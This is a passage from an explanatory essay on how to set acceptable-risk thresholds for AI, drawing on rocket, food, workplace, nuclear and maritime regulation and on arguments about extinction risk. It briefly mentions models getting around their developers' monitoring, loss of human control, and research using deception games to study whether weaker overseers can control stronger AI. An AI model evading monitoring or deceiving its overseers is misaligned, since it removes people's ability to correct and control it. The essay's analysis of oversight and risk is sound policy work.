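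Three times 30 is 90, so the total hardly changed. But for a rocket whose danger came almost entirely from debris, the limit more than tripled. Before the change, the operator could not apply its unused allowance for toxic gas to debris. Koessler and colleagues note that a limit should be lower when it covers fewer ways of causing harm, because it then covers a smaller part of the total risk.

This rule limits the expected number of casualties, not the probability of an accident. A one-in-10,000 chance of one casualty and a one-in-a-million chance of 100 casualties both come to 0.0001 expected casualties, so the limit treats them alike. To cover what this limit leaves out, the current regulations, in eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, also require operators to guard against failures with especially severe consequences, and they cap each member of the public's chance of becoming a casualty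 at one in a million per launch. Workers at neighbouring launch sites may face ten times that chance. In March 2026, the FAA (2026) announced that all its launch licensing would come under these regulations.

Like the guardrail's cutoff for a single action, a limit per launch does not cap the yearly total. The law firm Knobbe Martens counts 199 licensed commercial launches in 2025, up from nine in 2015. If every launch had carried the maximum risk allowed today, the expected casualty rate would have risen from one in about 1,100 years to one in about 50 years. The actual rate was probably much lower, since many launches may have been far below the limit.

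AI raises the same question with more parties involved. Suppose a government decides that the whole industry may cause at most a one-in-10,000 chance per year of a catastrophe that kills more than 1,000 people. Five developers each have four models in use, and each model could contribute to five kinds of harm: biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks, and loss of human control. Sharing the budget equally gives each combination

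(1/10,000) / (5 × 4 × 5) = 1/1,000,000 per year.

By the union bound, the industry stays within its budget if every combination stays within its share. If the limit of one in 10,000 applied to each model instead of to the whole industry, the total risk from the 20 models could reach one in 500. If it applied to each combination, the total could reach one in 100. The same number can therefore allow total risks that differ by a factor of 100, depending on what it applies to.

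As with the billion actions, the shares need not be equal, since a model with no information about nuclear weapons needs no nuclear allowance. The shares must also shrink as the industry grows. For example, a sixth developer with four models would cut each equal share to about one in 1.2 million.

A company cannot run such a budget on its own, because it doesn't control how many competitors it has or how much risk they create. It can limit the risk from its own models, but the industry's total depends on how many other companies do the same. The shares also limit the total only if every company measures from the same baseline. Otherwise, in the case of the five interchangeable models, each developer could report that it had used none of its share.

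### Which estimate has to be below the limit?

A threshold that specifies all six matters can still be ambiguous, because analysts rarely have a single estimate of the risk. They may have a range, and the limit could apply to the middle of it, the average or a value near the top.

For rockets, the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety recommended applying the limit of 0.0001 expected casualties to a "best estimate". The FAA accepts that such estimates are rough. Before one Delta II mission, the rocket had failed nine times in 227 launches, yet valid methods gave average estimates of its chance of failure from below 2% to above 4%. For a new rocket with two successes and no failures, the FAA's method gives a 28% chance of failure, but a rocket with a true failure rate of 56% would have nearly a one-in-five chance of succeeding in its first two launches.

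The FAA therefore rounds the result to one digit, so 149 in a million counts as 100 and passes. ACTA protested that this raised the limit by half. The FAA replied that the estimates were too uncertain for the difference between 100 and 149 to mean anything. That is a fair description of the estimates, but any limit needs a cutoff, and rounding down moved this one in the operators' favour.

Rounding matters little when estimates vary by a factor of 1,000, as they easily could for AI. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 90% chance that a safeguard works, in which case the yearly probability of catastrophe is one in a million. If it doesn't work, the probability is one in 1,000. The median estimate, with half of the analyst's belief on either side, is one in a million. The mean is

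0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in 10,000. The 95th percentile, the value that the analyst is 95% sure the true probability does not exceed, is one in 1,000. Under a limit of one in 100,000, the system passes comfortably if the limit applies to the median, misses by a factor of ten if it applies to the mean, and misses by a factor of 100 if it applies to the 95th percentile.

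The mean can be a stricter standard than an upper percentile. If the chance that the safeguard fails is 4% instead of 10%, the 95th percentile drops to one in a million and the system passes, but the mean is still about one in 24,000, which is too high. The mean includes the case where the safeguard fails, which the 95th percentile leaves out when its probability is below 5%.

The mean is the relevant probability for someone deciding whether to use the system once, but it depends heavily on the least certain number in the analysis, here the chance that the safeguard fails. A regulator could reasonably require both the mean and an upper percentile to be below the limit. A harm bound that holds with 95% confidence satisfies only the percentile test, because the remaining 5% chance that the bound is wrong can dominate the mean, as the 5% chance of a wrong guarantee dominated the total risk in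 the slot-machine game.

### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Because risk is hard to estimate, regulators and companies often set limits on things that are easier to measure. A *compute threshold* is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A *capability threshold* is based on what the model can do.

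Compute is easy to measure and even to forecast before training begins, but it is a poor guide to danger. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less compute, and that some large models may have only harmless abilities. Like Koessler and colleagues, the Forum would use compute only to select models for closer examination. Capability thresholds were the most common kind in companies' safety frameworks when the Forum wrote.

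The Forum also describes *outcome-based thresholds*, for which a developer names an intolerable outcome and tests whether its model could "uniquely" enable a route to it. This raises the baseline problem again, because a model does not uniquely enable a route that equivalent competing models also enable.

Koessler and colleagues recommend deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A developer can do this with a *risk model*, a description of the steps that lead from a model's abilities to harm. The developer first sets the risk threshold. Suppose it is the share from the earlier budget, which lets one model add at most one in a million to the annual chance of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people.

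The second step is to build the risk model. A complete one would include every route to harm, which is extremely difficult for a general-purpose technology, so Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with a few important scenarios. A very simple version for this scenario is

added risk = attempts per year × u × chance that a finished weapon kills more than 1,000,

where u is the increase in a group's chance of finishing a weapon when it has the model's help. Suppose that one group tries every ten years and that one finished weapon in ten would kill that many people. (Both figures are invented.) Then 0.1 × u × 0.1 must be no more than one in a million, so u can be at most one in 10,000.

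The third step is to find the level of ability at which u would reach that value. This is the weakest part of the method. If no unaided group could finish a weapon, showing directly, with 95% confidence, that u was below one in 10,000 would require a trial in which about 30,000 groups used the model and all of them failed. A developer would instead have to choose a substitute measure, such as a score on a test of laboratory knowledge, and ask experts which score corresponds to the forbidden increase. Koessler and colleagues also suggest using data on near misses and small-scale harm, extrapolating trends, and checking how much the answer changes when the assumptions change.

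Safeguards go into the same calculation. If the developer can use them to stop 99 in 100 groups from getting any useful help, u without the safeguards can be as high as one in 100. The single risk threshold therefore gives two capability thresholds, one at which the developer must add the safeguards and a higher one at which they are no longer enough.

Both depend on the invented figure of one attempt every ten years. If a group tried every year instead, the added risk would be ten times higher and would exceed the limit, although the model's abilities had not changed and its test scores were still below the capability threshold.

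## Standards for choosing the level, from other industries

A regulator who has decided which harms a threshold covers, where, and over what period still needs to choose a number. Regulators of food, workplaces, nuclear reactors and ships have all had to do this, and some tried for decades to regulate without a number.

### Rules that allowed no risk

In 1958 the US Congress prohibited food manufacturers from using any additive that causes cancer in people or animals. Under this rule, the Delaney Clause, officials had to ban such an additive even if the risk to someone eating a normal diet was tiny. Congress had set the acceptable number of cancers at zero, so nobody else had to choose a number.

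This became awkward as chemists learned to detect smaller traces and toxicologists tested more substances on rats at very high doses. In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed to ban saccharin, then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, because it had caused bladder tumours in rats, but Congress blocked the ban. For pesticides, the clause covered residues that became concentrated in processed food but not residues on raw crops, so a residue could be legal on a tomato and illegal in ketchup. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to exempt negligible risks, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the clause allowed no exemptions.

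In 1996, Congress exempted pesticide residues from the clause and required "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" instead. For pesticides that cause cancer, the EPA has generally interpreted this nearly absolute wording as a limit of about one in a million on the added lifetime risk. Averaged over 70 years, that is one in 70 million per year, which is 70 times stricter than the one in a million per year that Britain's HSE treats as very low. The clause still applies to other additives. In January 2025, the FDA relied on it to withdraw approval for a red food dye that causes cancer in male rats, although the agency said the mechanism does not occur in humans.

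The Supreme Court dealt with the same issue in 1980, in a case about benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the workplace limit from ten parts per million to one, the lowest level it considered feasible, because it assumed that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe. The Court struck down the new limit. Justice Stevens wrote in the leading opinion that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since people don't consider driving a car unsafe just because it carries some risk. Before lowering the limit, OSHA had to show that the existing exposure posed a significant risk. He suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly not significant, but that a one-in-1,000 chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be. These examples differ by a factor of a million, and he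 left the agency to decide where between them a risk becomes significant.

OSHA reissued the same limit of one part per million in 1987, this time with estimates of how many deaths from leukaemia it would prevent. Having to produce a number didn't change the limit but delayed it by seven years, because the Court had placed the burden of proof on the regulator. Under the Delaney Clause, a single convincing study in rats was enough to ban an additive, even if data about the size of the risk were missing. After the benzene case, missing data favoured the companies. For a technology with as little failure data as AI, who has to produce the estimate could easily matter more than which limit is chosen.

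### What people already accept

According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators who need a risk limit above zero have mostly chosen it by looking at the risks people already accept, copying the limits of another industry or country, or weighing costs against benefits.

Inferring what people accept from what they do is called *revealed preference*. The engineer Chauncey Starr applied it to technology in 1969. He assumed that society had arrived by trial and error at a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of familiar activities, so that accident records could show how much risk would be acceptable from a new one. He plotted the risk of death from various activities against their benefit in dollars per person. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. The acceptable risk, R, also seemed to rise with roughly the cube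 of the benefit, B:

R ∝ B³.

On this rule, a technology that was twice as beneficial could be eight times as dangerous.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted curves to Starr's own data and got different results. For voluntary activities, risk rose with the benefit to the power of 1.8. The involuntary group had only four members, which were motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Natural hazards have no benefit, so Starr had placed that point arbitrarily. Without that point, involuntary risk rose with the sixth power of the benefit. The two fitted curves also crossed, and where they cross, voluntary and involuntary risks are equal rather than differing by Starr's factor of 1,000. Otway and Cohen didn't propose replacing Starr's curves with their own, because moving a single point would change theirs drastically.

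Starr's other evidence for a cubic relationship came from miners, whose wages rose with the danger of their work. But most of a miner's wage is for the work itself. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for that, the rest rose roughly in proportion to the risk. They also found that smaller coal mines generally paid less than larger ones despite having higher accident rates, so the miners there were not accepting more danger in return for higher pay.

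The benefits were just as uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year by estimating how much national income would be lost without it. Otway and Cohen pointed out that the utility industry's output suggested $100 at most. Under the cube rule, this tenfold difference in the benefit becomes a thousandfold difference in the acceptable risk. The benefits of AI are much harder to estimate than those of electricity, which had been in use for most of a century by then.

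Even perfect accident statistics would not show whether people had accepted these risks or merely put up with them, because they don't record what people knew about the danger or what alternatives they had. In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked 76 people, recruited through the League of Women Voters in Oregon, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants generally considered the current risks too high and saw little relation between an activity's risk and its benefit. A relation appeared only after they had adjusted each risk to the level they would accept. The group agreed with Starr that larger benefits justify larger risks, but not that society had struck the right balance.

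Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the survey with 83 Americans recruited online in 2013. The ranking of the risks had barely changed. On a scale where the least risky item scored 10, nuclear power scored 64 and motor vehicles 50, although cars kill far more people. As in 1978, two qualities explained much of the pattern: how much dread a risk inspires, and how new and poorly understood it is. Dread now mattered more and was more closely connected with whether a risk is involuntary and hard to control.

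Both samples were small, the 30 items did not include AI, and people may demand more safety in a survey than they would pay for. Still, it would be odd to base a limit for AI on the risks people take when they drive, because drivers choose to drive and feel in control of the car. Someone could reasonably argue that dread is a mistake and that a death counts the same whatever caused it, but they would then need to justify the limit by something other than what people accept.

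### Copying a limit

Most regulators appear to have copied their risk limits from other regulators. Koessler and colleagues think this may be why so many limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year.

Britain and the Netherlands both use a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death as a threshold, but they apply it differently. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020) compares these and other limits from around the world. In the Netherlands, one in a million is the most that a chemical site or transport route may add to a neighbour's yearly risk of death. In Britain, it is the level below which regulators normally ask for no further reduction, and a risk up to 100 times higher can still be tolerable.

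Regulators disagree on the limit for accidents that kill many people. The limits below come from the formulas in the American survey, except the one for British chemical sites, which is the F-N line from HSE's former guidance.

| Limit | Applies to | Intolerable if 1,000 or more deaths are likelier than |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, transport of dangerous goods | the activity overall | 1 in 10,000 per year |
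| Britain, major chemical sites | one site | 1 in 100,000 per year |
| United States, natural gas terminals (an industry standard) | one site | 1 in 1 million per year |
| Belgium, regional limit | one site | 1 in 100 million per year |
| Netherlands, fixed sites | one site | 1 in 1 billion per year |
| Switzerland, road tunnels | 100 metres of tunnel | 1 in 1 billion per year |

The strictest and most lenient limits differ by a factor of 100,000, or five orders of magnitude. Koessler and colleagues report a spread of the same size, from one in a million to one in 100 billion, for the lower lines below which regulators consider the risk acceptable. (The British formula in the American survey would make the top of that range one in 10 million, which narrows the spread to four orders of magnitude.)

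Part of the difference comes from what each limit covers. A country with 100 kilometres of road tunnel has a thousand 100-metre sections, so the Swiss rule would allow a total risk of up to one in a million per year. That total is only 100 times lower than the British limit for transport.

But the British and Dutch limits for fixed sites both apply to a single site, and they still differ by a factor of 100 for accidents that kill ten or more people and 10,000 for those that kill 1,000 or more. The gap grows because the British line has a slope of −1 and the Dutch line a slope of −2, so under the Dutch rule an accident that is ten times as deadly must be 100 times as rare. The railway survey describes the British slope as "risk neutral" and steeper ones as a sign of greater aversion to disasters, so more research on a hazard such as chlorine tanks would not show which slope is right.

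The Federal Railroad Administration commissioned the survey to help it choose limits for trains that carry natural gas, a cargo with little accident history. The survey recommends a modified version of the limits for gas terminals, because a committee of experts had agreed on those limits and they fell near the middle of the range used elsewhere. Picking the middle protects a regulator from looking reckless or too strict. But if every new regulator does the same, regulators will increasingly agree without anyone having checked whether the original limits were any good.

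### Britain's two limits

Britain's nuclear regulator and its Health and Safety Executive (HSE) use the same two limits for a member of the public's annual risk of death. A risk above one in 10,000 is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". Neither body derived these limits from a formula. Koessler and colleagues name HSE among the regulators that looked at the risks people accept in common activities such as driving, an approach known as revealed preference. Countries that copied the British figures have therefore inherited some of that approach's weaknesses.

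Between the two limits, a company must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The legal test is older than the framework. In 1949, in a case about a miner killed when a roadway collapsed, the Court of Appeal held that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. "Practicable" therefore demands less than "possible". A company could always make a reactor slightly safer by spending another billion pounds, but the test does not always require it to. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, mistakenly uses "possible" when it spells out the abbreviation.

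In an ordinary cost-benefit test, a company would buy a safeguard only if it cost less than the harm it prevented. The ALARP test is biased towards safety. If C is the yearly cost of the safeguard, v the value of preventing a death, and ΔD the number of expected deaths per year that it prevents, the company must adopt it unless

C > g × v × ΔD,

where g is the factor at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. No law fixes g. At a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, HSE suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, and for the public a factor of 2 where the risk was low and 10 where it was high.

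The AI at the chemical plant had at most a one-in-100,000 chance per year of causing a leak that killed ten people, which comes to 0.0001 expected deaths per year. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, removing the whole risk is worth £200 a year, and with g at 10 the managers would have to spend up to £2,000 a year. They could therefore refuse to pay £50,000 a year for an independent shutdown system. Whether this is reasonable depends on how much one trusts the engineer's bound. If the true risk is 100 times higher than the bound, removing it is worth £20,000 a year. The managers would then have to spend up to £200,000 a year, so they would have to install the system.

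Because such calculations are fragile, British regulators rely heavily on established good practice. If most similar plants have a shutdown system, a manager will find it hard to argue that one isn't reasonably practicable. Nuclear companies set out their reasoning in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The regulator judges each one individually. Koessler and colleagues note that critics say ALARP is vague, encourages harmful caution and stifles innovation. The charge of vagueness is fair, since two inspectors could easily disagree about g. However, once a company has met a precise limit, it has no obligation under that limit to add a cheap safeguard, which is also why people have suggested using ALARP to counter complacency.

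### The American 0.1% rule

In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set two qualitative safety goals. Nuclear power should add no significant risk to the life and health of any individual, and its risk to society should be no greater than that of other practical ways to generate electricity, such as coal. The NRC then turned "no significant risk" into a number. For people living within a mile of a plant, the average risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

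Americans at the time had about a five-in-10,000 chance per year of dying in an accident, so the first rule works out at

0.001 × 0.0005 = 0.0000005,

or five in 10 million per year. The corresponding figure for cancer is about two in a million.

The NRC justified 0.1% on the grounds that a risk this small should give people who live near a reactor no special cause for concern. It also said that a larger addition would not necessarily be significant. This reasoning supports choosing some small percentage, but it does not favour 0.1% over 0.5% or 0.05%. The railway survey classes the rule as a "background risk" standard. It notes the advantage that a regulator can set such a limit before the new technology has had any accidents, and the disadvantage that the choice of background is a matter of judgement.

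Tying the limit to people's other accident risks has some odd consequences. If Americans became twice as likely to die on the roads or from drug overdoses, the rule would allow reactors to become more dangerous, though in practice analysts still tend to use the figures from the 1980s. The rule also applies to each plant separately, so if 1,000 technologies each used a 0.1% allowance, together they would double people's risk of accidental death.

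The rule also counts only deaths. The 2011 Fukushima accident forced more than 100,000 people from their homes, but an accident like it would barely count toward a limit on prompt deaths, because the radiation killed nobody promptly.

Regulators therefore set limits on earlier events as well. According to Behrens and Özcan, the NRC aims to keep the chance of serious damage to the reactor core below one in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the chance of a large release of radiation below one in a million. France's limit for core damage is one in 100,000. Limits of this kind are easier to compare with experience. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years and have suffered five well-known meltdowns, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one in 4,000 reactor-years, or two and a half times the NRC's limit for core damage. This rate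 doesn't show that American plants miss their target, since only one of the five reactors was in the United States and the Soviet design was unusually dangerous. But it would count against a claim that the world's reactors had a one-in-a-million chance of meltdown per reactor-year.

### The price of a death at sea

The maritime industry came closer than most to deriving its limits from costs and benefits. Its regulators took the ratio of deaths to revenue in aviation and applied it to ships. The guidelines of the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, express the result as a line on an F-N graph.

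To see how this works, imagine that airlines cause one passenger death for every $5 billion of revenue. (The figure is invented.) A ferry that earns $50 million a year would then have an allowance of 0.01 expected deaths per year. To spread this over accidents of different sizes, the regulator uses a line with a slope of −1, so that the permitted frequency of accidents killing N or more people is F₁/N. Adding up these frequencies for every N gives the expected number of deaths per year. If the ferry carries 1,000 people,

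0.01 = F₁ × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 7.5 × F₁,

so F₁ is about one in 750. Accidents that kill all 1,000 people may then happen at most once in about 750,000 years. The guidelines treat this line as the middle of a band. Risks more than ten times above it are intolerable, and risks more than ten times below it are negligible.

The method usefully lays out its steps, so a critic can see exactly where to disagree. But its ratio of deaths to dollars comes from aviation's actual record, and the regulators never showed that this ratio was right for flying. The calculation therefore relies on Starr's assumption that an established industry has already struck the right balance, and applies that balance to another industry.

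Basing the allowance on revenue causes further problems. Under the same invented ratio, an AI company that earned $50 billion a year would be allowed ten expected deaths a year, or twenty if it doubled its prices without losing customers. A developer that gave its model away would have no allowance, even if researchers used the model to find a new antibiotic. The two valuations of electricity suggest how large the error could be. The valuation based on the industry's output was at most a tenth of the one based on what the economy would lose without electricity.

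The railway survey rejected cost-benefit analysis for its own purposes because the method puts a price on life and because a change in the economy could make an approved activity unacceptable. Neither objection is decisive. A regulator who refuses to name a price still implies one whenever it decides that a precaution is too expensive. And if an activity has stopped doing much good, that seems a good reason to reconsider its risks.

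### What carries over to AI

The standards carry over best where an AI system does a job that people or older machines already do. The railway survey gives the example of a hydrogen filling station, which a regulator can compare with a petrol station. A regulator could similarly compare an automated car with human drivers, using decades of accident records. A general-purpose model has no single predecessor, because it may replace a search engine for one user and a laboratory supervisor for another. There is therefore no obvious equivalent to the NRC's comparison between nuclear power and coal.

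Limits on individual risk can serve as an upper limit for AI with little change, since dying because of an AI system is as bad for the victim as dying from a chlorine leak. But they give little protection against catastrophes, and the limits that do are hard to apply to AI. Regulators' limits differ by several orders of magnitude even for 1,000 deaths, and regulators have said little about anything larger. Switzerland's upper line stops at 10,000 deaths. Hong Kong and the Belgian authorities forbid activities that could kill more than 1,000 people, a rule that would be almost impossible to apply to a technology that might help someone start a pandemic. A regulator could extend one of the lines further, but the choice between the British and Dutch slopes would then make an enormous difference, and extending either as far as human extinction raises further problems.

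The lack of failure data affects all of these standards, because a limit is useful only if someone can tell whether a system meets it. Reactor engineers estimate risk partly from the recorded failure rates of pumps, valves and backup generators. AI developers have no comparable statistics for safeguards under attack by determined people. They could start by setting limits on events that precede serious harm, as nuclear regulators do with core damage. For example, a regulator could limit how often a model gets around its developer's monitoring, and compare the limit with the record after a year or two. Such a limit would still need an argument connecting those events to serious harm, and that argument would be much less certain than the physics of a reactor meltdown.

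Koessler and colleagues suggest that AI may need a systematic cost-benefit analysis because its benefits may not resemble those of any other industry. They are probably right that no other industry's number will suit AI. But a full analysis would need an estimate of AI's total benefits, and such estimates could easily differ by more than a factor of ten. The British framework seems more useful here, more for its structure than its figures. It sets an upper limit that no benefit can normally justify exceeding and, below that, a duty to take precautions, with each one judged separately. A regulator can judge a precaution by its cost and roughly how much harm it would prevent, without having to value everything the technology does.

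The estimate of risk can also be cruder. Take a safeguard that costs £1 million a year and would halve the chance, p, of an event that kills 10,000 people. At £2 million per death and with g at 10, the developer must adopt it if

1,000,000 ≤ 10 × 2,000,000 × 10,000 × p/2,

which is true whenever p is at least one in 100,000 per year. An expert who puts p at one in 1,000 and another who puts it at one in ten can agree on this safeguard, although their estimates differ by a factor of 100. If the precaution were instead a delay in release that cost £1 billion a year and had the same effect, the cutoff would be one in 100, and the two experts would disagree about whether the developer had to wait.

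## What level is acceptable when the harm is human extinction?

Regulators have set few limits for accidents that kill more than 10,000 people, and human extinction would kill about 800,000 times that number. It would also prevent every later generation from existing and leave nobody to learn from the mistake. Proposed acceptable levels range from a one in a million billion chance per year to a one-time 97% chance of killing everyone. The lowest figures mostly come from counting only the deaths, and the highest from also counting what the survivors would gain.

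### From a meltdown to extinction

Stuart Russell, who helped write the guaranteed safe AI proposal, reasoned from nuclear power. He said that if one in ten million per year is an acceptable chance of a meltdown, then the acceptable chance of extinction has to be between one in 100 million and one in a billion (quoted in Whitworth 2025, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*). Presumably he also meant these per year. He has urged governments to set acceptable levels for each type of consequence (NDTV, *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell’s Note To World*).

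Russell's starting point is 1,000 times stricter than the American limit for core damage, which is one in 10,000 per reactor-year. If he had started from the American limit and still made the limit for extinction 10 to 100 times stricter, he would have accepted a chance of extinction between one in 100,000 and one in a million per year.

His next step treats extinction as only 10 to 100 times worse than a meltdown. Suppose a meltdown kills 10,000 people. (The Chernobyl Forum, led by United Nations agencies, estimated up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed in 1986, and other estimates are much higher.) At one in ten million per year, that comes to 0.001 expected deaths per year. For extinction to cause no more expected deaths than this, its probability would have to be at most

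0.001 / 8,000,000,000 ≈ 10^−13,

or about one in ten trillion per year. This is roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times stricter than Russell's range, which allows between 8 and 80 expected deaths per year.

Russell's range still looks strict as a limit on individual risk. Each person's chance of dying would be 100 to 1,000 times lower than the one-in-a-million annual risk that Britain's HSE treats as very low. The range looks lenient only when one adds up the expected deaths across the whole population.

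HSE's limit for 50 deaths is one in 5,000 per year. Extended along a slope of −1 (F = 0.01/N), it allows eight billion deaths at a frequency of about 10^−12, or one in a trillion per year, which is similar to the result of the meltdown comparison. The Dutch limit, which has a slope of −2, would allow about 10^−23. The British and Dutch limits differ by a factor of 100 for accidents that kill ten people, but by about 80 billion for extinction. Nobody chose either slope with extinction in mind, and HSE doubted that its criteria suited even a dam, so these extensions are weak evidence of what anyone would accept.

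The American 0.1% rule can also produce a figure. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes, at about one in 10,000 per century, or one in a million per year. Allowing AI to raise that risk by 0.1% gives a limit of one in a billion per year, the strict end of Russell's range. But the limit depends heavily on which background risk is used. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites Ord's estimate that the total risk of extinction by 2100 is about one in six, with about ten percentage points from AI. The remaining seven points or so come mostly from other human activities, such as engineering pandemics. Applying the 0.1% rule to this larger background would allow about 700 times as much risk from AI.

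Levels this low are also very hard to verify, because even a tiny chance of a mistake in the safety argument could add as much risk as the level allows.

### The bomb test and the collider

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might get hot enough to set off a runaway nuclear reaction in the air or the oceans. Arthur Compton, who directed the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote in his 1956 memoir that he and Robert Oppenheimer had agreed never to make the bombs without a firm and reliable conclusion that this could not happen, but he gave no acceptable probability.

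The number appeared three years later in an article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. By her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Some later accounts, including a 2025 report in *The Guardian*, give one in three million instead, which is nine times stricter and probably a garbled version of Buck's figure. A three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive in 1945, about 2.3 billion people, comes to about 7,000 expected deaths.

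Probably no one calculated either number. The surviving report on the question, LA-602, dates from 1946, the year after the test, and gives no probability. In it, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin argued that heated air would lose energy as radiation faster than nuclear reactions could replace it. Häggström (2025) points out in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that the report's last sentence still called further work "highly desirable". Hans Bethe, who led the bomb project's theoretical division, later insisted that probabilities had never been involved because ignition was impossible.

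Bethe was right that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, but a proof that something is impossible can be wrong. In 1954 American physicists left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their predictions for a hydrogen bomb, and the bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected yield. A figure like three in a million could only have been a judgement about how likely the physicists were to have made such a mistake.

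In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of an advanced AI. He said it was not enough for companies to feel good about their systems. His own estimate, about 90%, drew on work with three of his students, who modelled how often a weaker overseer can control a stronger AI and tested the idea with games such as Mafia, where some players try to deceive the others. Small games are weak evidence for such a high figure. The constant would also only estimate the risk, so a company that published one would still have to decide what probability would make it stop, as Compton did in the story.

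In 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened on Long Island, physicists again considered whether an experiment could destroy the world. Some people feared the collider might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that could convert all the matter it touched into strange matter. Two groups replied that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or causing more stellar explosions than astronomers observe. One group calculated from this that the chance of a catastrophe was at most one in 50 million, and suggested that this bound was reassuring enough by itself.

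The physicist Adrian Kent disagreed. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2004), he multiplied the bound by a world population of six billion and got 120 expected deaths. The same calculation with the other group's most conservative bound gives 60,000. Kent argued that, to be consistent with established policy on radiation hazards, the risk should be no higher than about 10^−15 per year, even if future generations were given no weight. At that level, the collider would cause one expected death about every 170,000 years. He thought there was a respectable case for a much lower limit if future lives were also counted.

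Kent was criticising upper bounds, and the true risk may have been far below them. One of the groups also had theoretical reasons to rule out a catastrophe. But a laboratory that offers a bound as sufficient reassurance has to show that the bound is low enough, and neither group had agreed beforehand how low that was. Kent wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to help set such thresholds well in advance.

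Kent's limit is about 1,000 times lower than the extended British line, partly because that line marks where risk becomes intolerable. HSE's former guidance set the level it considered broadly acceptable a hundred times below the intolerable one, and Kent's limit is within about a factor of ten of that. None of these calculations includes any benefit, an omission that is easier to defend for a collider than for AI.

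### What a richer world would be worth

Imagine a single gamble in which everyone dies with probability p, and otherwise everyone becomes permanently richer. Let U₀ be the value of a year of life today, U₁ the value of a year in the richer world, and zero the value of being dead. The gamble has a higher expected value than staying put if (1 − p) × U₁ is greater than U₀, so the break-even risk is

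p* = 1 − U₀/U₁.

The formula requires a monetary value for life. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses the standard American valuation of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old. This is about $250,000 for each remaining year, or six times what an average person consumes in a year.

The break-even risk also depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. Economists often use *log utility*, in which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. With consumption, c, set to 1 today, log utility is 6 + ln c. A tenfold increase in consumption raises it from 6 to 8.3, so the break-even risk is 1 − 6/8.3, or about 28%. Another common choice, a curvature of 2, makes extra money lose its value faster. Utility is then 7 − 1/c, a tenfold increase raises it from 6 to 6.9, and the break-even risk is about 13%. With this curvature, even infinite wealth would justify a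 risk of only one in seven, because utility can never exceed 7.

Jones studied a more gradual version. He supposed that AI would make consumption grow by 10% a year while causing a 1% chance of extinction each year, and asked when people should switch it off. He calls the risk figures completely made up. With log utility, the first year of growth adds 0.1 to wellbeing, while the 1% chance of losing everything reduces expected wellbeing by 0.06, so running the AI is worthwhile. As people become richer, they have more to lose, and the expected yearly loss rises. It equals the yearly gain after 40 years, which is when they should switch the AI off. By then, consumption is 55 times higher and the accumulated chance of extinction is 33%.

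If the yearly risk is 2%, however, the first year's loss is 0.12 and its gain only 0.1, so people should never switch the AI on. The same person would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in the first case and none in the second. The 33% applies only to the first case's combination of risk and gain, and is not a general limit under log utility. With a curvature of 2 and a yearly risk of 1%, people should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction.

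According to Jones, poorer people should accept more risk from AI because extra money is worth more to them. With a curvature of 2, a year of life is worth only two and a half years' consumption to someone who consumes half the American average. That person would gain from running the AI for a while even at a 2% yearly risk, a level the average American should refuse.

The results also depend on how bad death is assumed to be. The newsletter Faster, Please! describes an economic analysis in which people with realistic risk aversion would accept a chance of extinction only if it were below one in 100,000. One way to get a figure that low is to treat extinction as a fall in consumption to a hundred-thousandth of today's level. With a utility of −1/c, the break-even risk for a tenfold gain in consumption is then about nine in a million instead of 13%. But most people probably do not think death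 is 100,000 times as bad as an ordinary year of life is good, so the higher figures rest on a more plausible assumption.

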